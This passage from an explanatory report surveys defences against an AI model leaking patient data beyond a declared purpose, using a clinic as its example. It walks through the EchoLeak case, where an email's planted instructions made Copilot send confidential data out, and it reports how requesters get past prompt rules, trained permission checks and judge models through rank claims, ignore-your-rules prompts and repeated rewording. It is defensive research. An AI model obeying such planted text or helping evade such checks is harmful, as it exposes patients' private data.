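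| ArguShield | 9% | 6% | 97% | 97% |

The models released the least data under the privacy instruction, but they also left out data that the tasks needed. Such instructions are not always this effective. In a study for a similar system that rewrites tool arguments, *ToolMinimize* (2026) found that 36% to 76% of calls still leaked private data after such prompts.

ArguShield's task success depends on a simulated user who approves every value the system holds back. When the simulated user refused them all, success fell only to 93%, so most tasks did not need the withheld values. The clinic could not let the clerk answer these approval requests, like the permission requests in Sharma and colleagues' design. It would have to send them to someone else or treat them as refused.

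Fu and Fu removed each check in turn, and unauthorized release rose most without the check on the receiving tool. This fits the clinic's case, where a diagnosis belongs in a referral letter to a specialist but not in a text message. The remaining errors were mostly minor. On standard tasks, the system wrongly released 2% of restricted high-consequence values, such as medical and financial data, and 55% of restricted low-consequence ones, such as preferences.

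Dong and colleagues propose a stricter monitor that takes the purpose and destination from trusted records, so the model cannot relabel either. They tested it only on calls constructed from 12 existing sessions. It blocked all 21 prohibited calls and allowed all three authorized ones, which shows that the software follows its rules on simple cases. The monitor detects exact values and conversions that someone has registered in advance, such as an income bracket turned into a product tier, but it would miss most paraphrases.

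Both systems check tool calls. Fu and Fu explicitly exclude the assistant's final answer and any shared memory from their check, so it would not catch a clerk reading the diagnosis in the assistant's reply.

### Filtering what the model writes

An output filter examines the finished text before anyone receives it. The simplest kind searches for exact values from fields that the purpose does not cover. Suppose the record of one of tomorrow's patients says "type 2 diabetes", and the clinic's filter looks for those words in the reminder:

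| Draft reminder | Does the filter stop it? | What a reader can learn |
|---|---|---|
| "Your type 2 diabetes review is at 10.30." | Yes | the diagnosis |
| "Your blood sugar review is at 10.30." | No | almost the same, in other words |
| "Please bring your insulin at 10.30." | No | that the patient probably has diabetes |
| "Your appointment is at 10.30 on Thursday." | No | the diagnosis, if the reader knows the timetable |

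The clinic could add "blood sugar" and "insulin" to the list, but it would need similar entries for every condition and every language it uses for reminders. The longer list would also block harmless messages. The last draft contains only what a reminder should contain, so no filter can improve it.

A filter can even confirm a guess if it blocks an answer only when the text matches the patient's real diagnosis. The clerk can try several conditions and see which one the filter blocks. The clinic can prevent this by blocking every mention of a medical condition, whether or not the patient has it.

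A second language model can judge meaning instead of matching words. Yang and colleagues tried this alongside four other measures. With a memory system called A-Mem, the results were:

| Measure | Cases disclosed, before and after | Tasks completed, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the model to protect privacy | 13.9% → 13.2% | 20.2% → 20.2% |
| Mask personal values in the records | 13.9% → 0% | 20.2% → 5.2% |
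| Replace names and identifiers that link records | 13.9% → 5.6% | 20.2% → 19.2% |
| Retrieve only one record | 13.9% → 0% | 20.1% → 13.2% |
| Have a second model edit the answer | 13.9% → 0% | 20.1% → 27.8% |

The second model scored better on both task completion and disclosure, but its gain in completed tasks is misleading. Some tasks counted as complete only if the answer left out unrelated personal information, so deleting that information raised the score. Tasks judged on their content showed no gain. The disclosure measure is also lenient, because it counts only answers that give the service, place and date together, so an answer that revealed the counselling but omitted the date would not count.

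The filter also had information about what each task permitted. The clinic would have to supply that information from its own policy, and the second model would still be judging text that the clerk had helped to shape.

### Keeping purposes apart

The clinic can avoid many of these judgements by starting a fresh session for each grant and loading only the 3 fields for the 40 patients. Then K_n = R_n, and the model has no diagnosis to copy, however the clerk words her note. It might still guess a diagnosis from the appointment time.

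A fresh session has to exclude everything derived from earlier ones. Chung and Badhe treat summaries, inferred facts and embeddings as private data because each can reveal the material it came from. If the assistant saved a summary of the morning's referral letter, deleting the letter would not be enough. Stored tool results have to be excluded too.

This separation does not impair reminders, which do not depend on earlier conversations, but other work does depend on them. When Yang and colleagues removed all history, disclosure fell to zero, but the agent fully or partly declined 53% of the requests. A doctor who follows a patient over several months needs the assistant to remember earlier visits. The clinic could keep a separate memory for that patient and purpose, and prevent the front desk's sessions from opening it.

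### EchoLeak and the outsider

In January 2025, researchers at the security company Aim found a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches an organisation's email and files. The flaw, which they named EchoLeak, shows how an outsider can exploit data in a model's context. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, classifies it as an "LLM Scope Violation", in which instructions from an untrusted source make a model use trusted data without the user's explicit consent.

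*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes an attack in which the attacker could not use Copilot and only had to send an email to an employee. When the employee later asked Copilot an ordinary question, Copilot could retrieve that email along with internal material. Instructions in the email then made Copilot put confidential data into a web address, which the employee's software contacted without the employee clicking anything.

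Microsoft fixed the flaw in May 2025, before it became public on 11 June. The GCVE (2025) vulnerability record lists no known exploitation. It includes severity scores of 9.3 out of 10 from Microsoft and 7.5 from the US National Vulnerability Database.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) attributes the danger to the combination of outside text that could steer the system, access to confidential data, and an unrestricted way to send that data out. Blocking the outgoing request would have stopped the theft, but neither that nor the read-only connection in the Supabase case would stop the clinic's clerk.

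"Scope" also means something different in the two cases. Copilot used files that the employee was entitled to read, so a check on the employee's permissions would have passed. Ravia objects that an outside email could reach those files. The clerk, by contrast, exceeds the scope of her own declared purpose. Loading only the data that a task needs helps against both attackers, since neither can extract a file or a diagnosis that the model never received.

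## How well models can judge scope and purpose

An enforcement point can keep diagnoses out of a reminder session, but it cannot determine whether a sentence in the clerk's note belongs in a reminder, because that requires interpreting the sentence. Several designs use a language model for this, either the assistant itself or a second model that checks the assistant's work. The experiments on these designs differ in whether the attacker may be the requester, which determines how far their results apply to the clerk.

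### Rules written into the prompt

The easiest defence to add is a rule in the developer's instructions, such as "use only names, telephone numbers and appointment times". Uppala (2026), in *Prompts Don't Protect*, measured how well such a rule restricts an agent's choice of tools. The experiment used a registry of 507 tools, each labelled with a domain such as payments, analytics or identity. Each agent had permission to use tools from one domain. Uppala wrote 200 tasks that tempted the agent to use a tool from another domain. Fifty tasks named the forbidden operation, 50 only implied it, 50 included a claim that the requester had a higher rank, and 50 opened with a harmless request.

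The unauthorized invocation rate is the share of tasks in which the model chose a tool from the forbidden domain. Uppala measured it with no rule, with instructions that listed every permitted tool and prohibited the rest, and with a proxy. The proxy, a program between the model and the tools, removed the forbidden tools from the list of available tools before the model received it.

| Model | No rule | List of permitted tools in the prompt | Proxy |
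|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.5% | 37.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 11.5% | 0% |

The models had to choose a tool in every task. Without a rule they had nothing to disobey, so the figures of 48.5% to 68.5% measure how tempting the tasks were. The abstract's statement that the models did this even when instructed not to applies only to the lower figures in the next column. Listing the permitted tools helped Llama a lot but Qwen very little. Uppala found no reliable link between a model's general ability and its compliance, so a developer would have to test each model. The study tried only one wording of the rule, and a better one might lower the rates.

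Forcing a choice probably understated how well Haiku would do in practice. In a separate test where the models could decline to call any tool, Uppala gave them 100 requests that no permitted tool could satisfy. With the rule in the prompt, Haiku made no call for 99% of them, Qwen for 35% and Llama for 13%. But Haiku's result may reflect a general tendency not to call tools, since it completed fewer than 20% of the legitimate requests in the same test.

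In this study, the hostile text is the task itself, so the attacker may be the requester. In one task, someone claiming to be the chief financial officer told an analytics agent to override its access controls and issue a refund. Without a rule, Haiku chose the payment tool. Claims of rank succeeded against Haiku in 96% of tasks without the rule and 22% with it. The clinic's clerk could make a similar claim in her note.

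The proxy's 0% follows from its design, like the zeros in Hagverdiyev's experiment. A model cannot choose a tool that is missing from its list, and the proxy checks the agent's role again when a call arrives. The role comes from a signed token, so the requester's wording cannot change it. But the proxy sorts tools by domain and does not check whose record a call requests. If the clinic's assistant used one record-reading tool for both reminders and referral letters, the proxy would have to leave that tool on the list, and the clinic would still need its row and field filters.

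### Training a model to check permissions

*Chain-of-Authorization* builds the check into the model through training. The developer attaches permission labels to the user, to each retrieved document and to each tool. The user's labels go into the system prompt, the part of the input that the developer controls. Before it answers, the model has to write down

1. which permissions the question, documents and tools require,
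2. which permissions the user holds, and
3. whether the user's permissions cover the required ones.

Let X be the whole input, T the written check and Y the answer. The model generates the check first and then the answer:

P(T, Y | X) = P(T | X) × P(Y | X, T)

The answer therefore depends on the check as well as the input, and a written finding of "mismatch" should lead to a refusal. The training examples cover users who hold every required permission, users who hold only the wrong ones, and members of the public who hold none. Only the examples with fully authorized users end with an answer. The clinic's clerk would belong in the second group, since her permissions are valid but do not cover diagnoses.

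The researchers trained three small models (1.7 to 8 billion parameters) on five datasets covering hazardous science, general knowledge, questions about documents and commands to a mobile phone. The models refused nearly all unauthorized requests. For authorized users, accuracy on the phone commands was within one percentage point of that of models given ordinary training, but accuracy on general knowledge was 3 to 10 points lower.

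Here too, the requester may be the attacker. The researchers added jailbreak instructions to unauthorized questions about hazardous science, had GPT-4o rewrite the questions as persuasive appeals, and used an automated method that revises its prompt after each failure. When users had the wrong permissions, the attacks succeeded in at most 0.27% of cases on every model. When users had no permissions, the two larger models did equally well, but the smallest, Qwen3-1.7B, failed in 4.5% to 9.1% of cases under the jailbreak and persuasion attacks. It also failed in 6.5% of cases with no attack, so much of this was ordinary error.

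These are good results, but the test questions came from the same datasets as the training examples and used the same kinds of labels. The labels mark things like a question's subject or a document's title, but never a purpose. The clinic would need training data in which the same diagnosis is permitted for a referral letter and forbidden for a reminder.

Another experiment tested whether the written check controls the answer. When the researchers inserted a false finding, such as a mismatch, into the check for authorized requests, refusals rose from 0% to 100%. This is reassuring when the check is accurate, but it also suggests that a clerk who got the model to write a false "match" would get her answer. The paper does not report a test of that case.

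### Adjusting the model from inside

As a model processes text, each of its layers represents the text as a long list of numbers, called activations. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models*, found that the same question produces different activations depending on the permission that accompanies it, and that the activations for each permission cluster together. Their method uses these clusters without any further training:

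1. For each permission p, average the activations of some sample questions at a few middle layers. The average is the permission's anchor, c_p.
2. When a user with permission p asks a question, measure how far its activation h lies from c_p.
3. If the distance is small, let the model answer. If it is very large, refuse.
4. If the distance is in between, shift the activation and let the model continue.

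The shift is

h′ = h + α(c_p − h) − β Σ (c_j − h)

where the sum covers every permission j that the user lacks. The α term pulls the activation towards the permitted anchor, and the β term pushes it away from the others. Zhang and colleagues set α to 0.6 and β to 0.02, because stronger pulls made the answers less fluent.

*PERMIT* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains the shift instead of calculating it from averages. The paper found that permissions affect only a small part of the activations. In Qwen2.5-7B, 13 of 3,584 directions accounted for 80% of the variation between permissions. PERMIT therefore learns a small set of directions and adjusts the activations only along those, leaving the rest of the model unchanged.

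In both studies, the attacker can be the requester. The attacker in Zhang and colleagues' study is almost exactly the hostile requester, a logged-in user with limited permissions who can ask unlimited questions and adapts the prompts. They used 11,000 invented questions to five company departments, and their attacks impersonated other roles. Sun and colleagues used about 16,000 documents from a medical system, with four staff roles and four permission levels for each. Their attackers told the model to ignore its rules or claimed to be administrators.

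| Test under attack | Model | Disclosure with a rule in the prompt | Disclosure with adjusted activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company departments | Llama3-8B | 27.8% | 9.3% |
| Company departments | Qwen3-8B | 27.8% | 10.1% |
| Company departments | Gemma-7B | 31.0% | 8.4% |
| Medical records | Llama3.1-8B | 14.0% | 1.0% |

The medical test is closest to the clinic's problem, because the model had the restricted fields in its context and had to leave them out of its answers. The attacks in this test targeted only the Llama model. On Qwen2.5-7B, PERMIT still leaked restricted information in 2.5% of cases without any attack, compared with 42.2% for a rule in the prompt. Sun and colleagues claim no formal guarantee and present PERMIT as an addition to existing access control.

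For reminders, the clinic can do better by never giving the model the diagnosis. Adjusted activations might help when the model has to use a fact without revealing it, such as when choosing preparation instructions for a patient's condition. The clinic would need to run its own model, since companies that sell online access to a model rarely let customers change its activations. It would also need to test whole conversations, because Zhang and colleagues tested only single questions, and a persistent clerk could collect an answer in pieces.

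### Judges outside the assistant

In *MetaPermit* (Ma, Hariri and colleagues, 2026), a separate judge model answers five fixed questions about each tool call the assistant proposes, and ordinary software decides whether to allow the call.

| Question about the call | Possible answers |
|---|---|
| Does the user want an action, or only a conversation? | action, conversation |
| Is the user's goal clear? | clear, ambiguous, incomprehensible |
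| Could the action do irreversible harm or disclose private data? | high risk, low risk |
| Does the tool serve the user's goal? | directly, as a prerequisite, in support, no |
| Does the user's request justify the arguments? | yes, no |

The software checks each tool call against an ordered list of rules, applies the first that fits, and refuses the call if none does. Suppose a user asks an agent to refund Bob, and an outsider has planted a note telling the agent to pay Eve. The payment tool serves the user's goal, but the request gives no reason to pay Eve, so the software refuses the call. The agent can then try again with Bob's account.

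Ma and colleagues ran 7,545 attack cases on each of two large models, and no planted instruction led to a harmful call. The automatic scoring counted six successes, but in all six the attacker's text appeared only in the model's reasoning, where the model was rejecting it. The protection also lowered the share of users' tasks completed during attacks, from 62.8% to 53.9% with MiniMax-M2.7 and from 62.4% to 50.1% with Qwen3-235B. The drop was largest on open-ended tasks, and on Qwen's shopping tasks the share fell from 45% to 9%.

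These scores do not measure request manipulation. MetaPermit's threat model excludes an attacker who can change the user's request, and its most effective questions compare the call with that request. The researchers gave the judge 95 malicious calls along with text designed to mislead it. The question about the tool blocked 94 of them, and the question about the arguments blocked all 95. But the clerk's own request for her neighbour's diagnosis would pass both questions, and the rules permit a risky action when the user's goal is clear. The design accepts new questions, so the clinic could add a sixth about the declared purpose. The judge would then have to interpret an attacker's own request, which these experiments did not test.

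*ToolFence* does most of its authorization before the agent starts. A model reads only the user's request and trusted descriptions of the tools, and compiles the request into a list of permitted calls. For a payment, the list might contain one transfer, to the named recipient, for the stated amount. Ordinary software then allows a call only if

right stage AND right tool AND permitted arguments AND uses remaining > 0

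The per-call judge described earlier now handles only legitimate steps that the list left out.

On AgentDojo, no attack succeeded with any of the four models tested. Poisoned tool descriptions succeeded in about 6% to 7% of cases on the two models in the main results. Long attacks, in which the harmful step appears only after several legitimate ones, succeeded in 20% to 38% of cases, depending on the model. In a further comparison with Llama3.3-70B, the full system let 5.1% of attacks through. Removing the checks on arguments raised this to 24.0%. Replacing the compiled list with a judge that reviewed every call raised it to 7.0% and doubled the running time.

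ToolFence also assumes that the authenticated request is honest, so its scores are no better a measure of request manipulation. In a test of 285 unauthorized calls, the most detailed version of the checks wrongly allowed five. All five came from a single task where that assumption failed, because the request itself gave the attacker's account number as that of the user's new landlord. The software allowed the calls because it found the number in the request. The paper describes this as an intrinsic limitation of checking where a value came from, and the clerk could exploit it just as she could with ROPE.

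### How models compare with people

The clinic's alternative to a model judge is a person, and people are not especially careful either. Groschupp, Lain and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?*, collected 14,682 decisions from 307 smartphone users about whether an app should have access to data or devices such as contacts, photos or the microphone. Six models made the same kinds of decision, and each agreed with the majority of users on 75% to 86% of tasks.

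Twelve of the tasks had a clearly correct answer. Every model allowed access in the six where the app could not work without it. In the other six, where the app had no good reason to ask, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 always refused, while Grok 3 and DeepSeek-V3 refused only three times. A majority of users refused in four of those six, and individual users refused such requests only 55% of the time. When users disagreed with GPT-4o and then read its reasons, they accepted its decision 49% of the time.

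In this study, the requester is an app that may ask for more access than it needs, but the study assumes that apps do not try to trick the model. Yet some models granted plainly unnecessary access because the reason sounded plausible, for instance that a booking app needs the user's location. A hostile requester would choose its reason more carefully. Models that review a declared purpose before access is granted have the same weakness.

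A clinic can let a model decide easy cases and send doubtful ones to a manager only if the model is less confident in the doubtful cases. GPT-4o was more confident when more users had made the same decision (a correlation of 0.51), but GPT-4.1's confidence had no measurable relation to how many users agreed.

### Repeated attempts

A judge with a low error rate may still fail against someone who keeps trying. Suppose it misses a share m of hostile attempts, and the clerk tries n times. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is

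1 − (1 − m)^n

For a judge that misses 2%, 50 attempts give 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%.

| Share of attempts missed | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 65% | 99.5% |
| 2% | 2% | 18% | 64% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% | 5% |

The 10% row is close to what Zhang and colleagues measured, and their attacker may ask unlimited questions.

Real attempts are not fully independent, but repeating an identical request can still improve the clerk's chances because models do not always give it the same verdict. Ma and colleagues submitted 50 authorization queries 20 times each without changing a word. MetaPermit gave the same verdict all 20 times for only 42% of the queries, and a judge that simply answered "allow" or "deny" did so for 32%. However, an average of 90% of MetaPermit's verdicts matched the most common one for that query, so a request that the judge usually refuses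 will probably fail again.

By this reasoning, 64% is too high for a clerk who only repeats the same request, but it may be too low for one who learns from each refusal and rewords her request. The 2% is an average over attacks written in advance, whereas she can abandon wordings that fail.

A rate limit of three attempts a day keeps her chance of success on any one day to about 6%, but she still reaches 50 attempts in 17 working days. An alert to the practice manager works better, because if the manager stops her after the third refusal, her total chance stays at about 6%.

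Honest staff also get refusals. If an honest clerk uses the assistant 20 times a day and the judge wrongly refuses 2% of her requests, she will reach a third refusal and trigger an alert about every seven or eight working days. The manager will soon stop reading the alerts. If the count resets each night, she will trigger an alert on fewer than 1% of days, but a hostile clerk can then make two attempts a day without an alert and reach 50 in five weeks.

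A filter that takes its scope from the session does not have this problem, because the clerk can ask for a diagnosis fifty times and get the same result each time.

### What only a judge can assess

The argument for using model judges is that no typed rule can express some questions. For example, if the clerk's note says "tell each patient to bring whatever their condition requires", the assistant might guess some conditions from the appointment times and mention them in the messages. Field checks and word lists can both miss such a message, but a model could recognise that it reveals a medical condition.

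Most such notes will come from honest people who did not think about who else might read them. They are not searching for a wording that gets past the judge, so the repetition problem hardly arises. Scores from tests with honest requests are also more relevant here. A judge that caught 98 of every 100 careless notes would be worth having if it seldom blocked good ones.

Model judges could also help with open-ended work, such as investigating a patient's complaint, where the fixed limit allows access to the patient's whole file. If the complaint is about a bill, a model could flag the clerk's request for a psychiatric report from ten years ago as possibly unnecessary.

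A judge, like a scope derived from the clerk's request, is safest if it can only narrow the limits the clinic has already set. Then, even if the clerk completely deceived the judge, she could read at most the 120 values for reminders, or one patient's file for the complaint.

The clinic can also choose what the judge is given. To check a reminder, the judge needs the draft message and the declared purpose from the structured request, but not the clerk's note explaining why an exception is justified. The clerk can still influence the draft, since the assistant reads her note, but she cannot present her argument to the judge directly. The clinic would have to measure how many hostile drafts the judge still approved.
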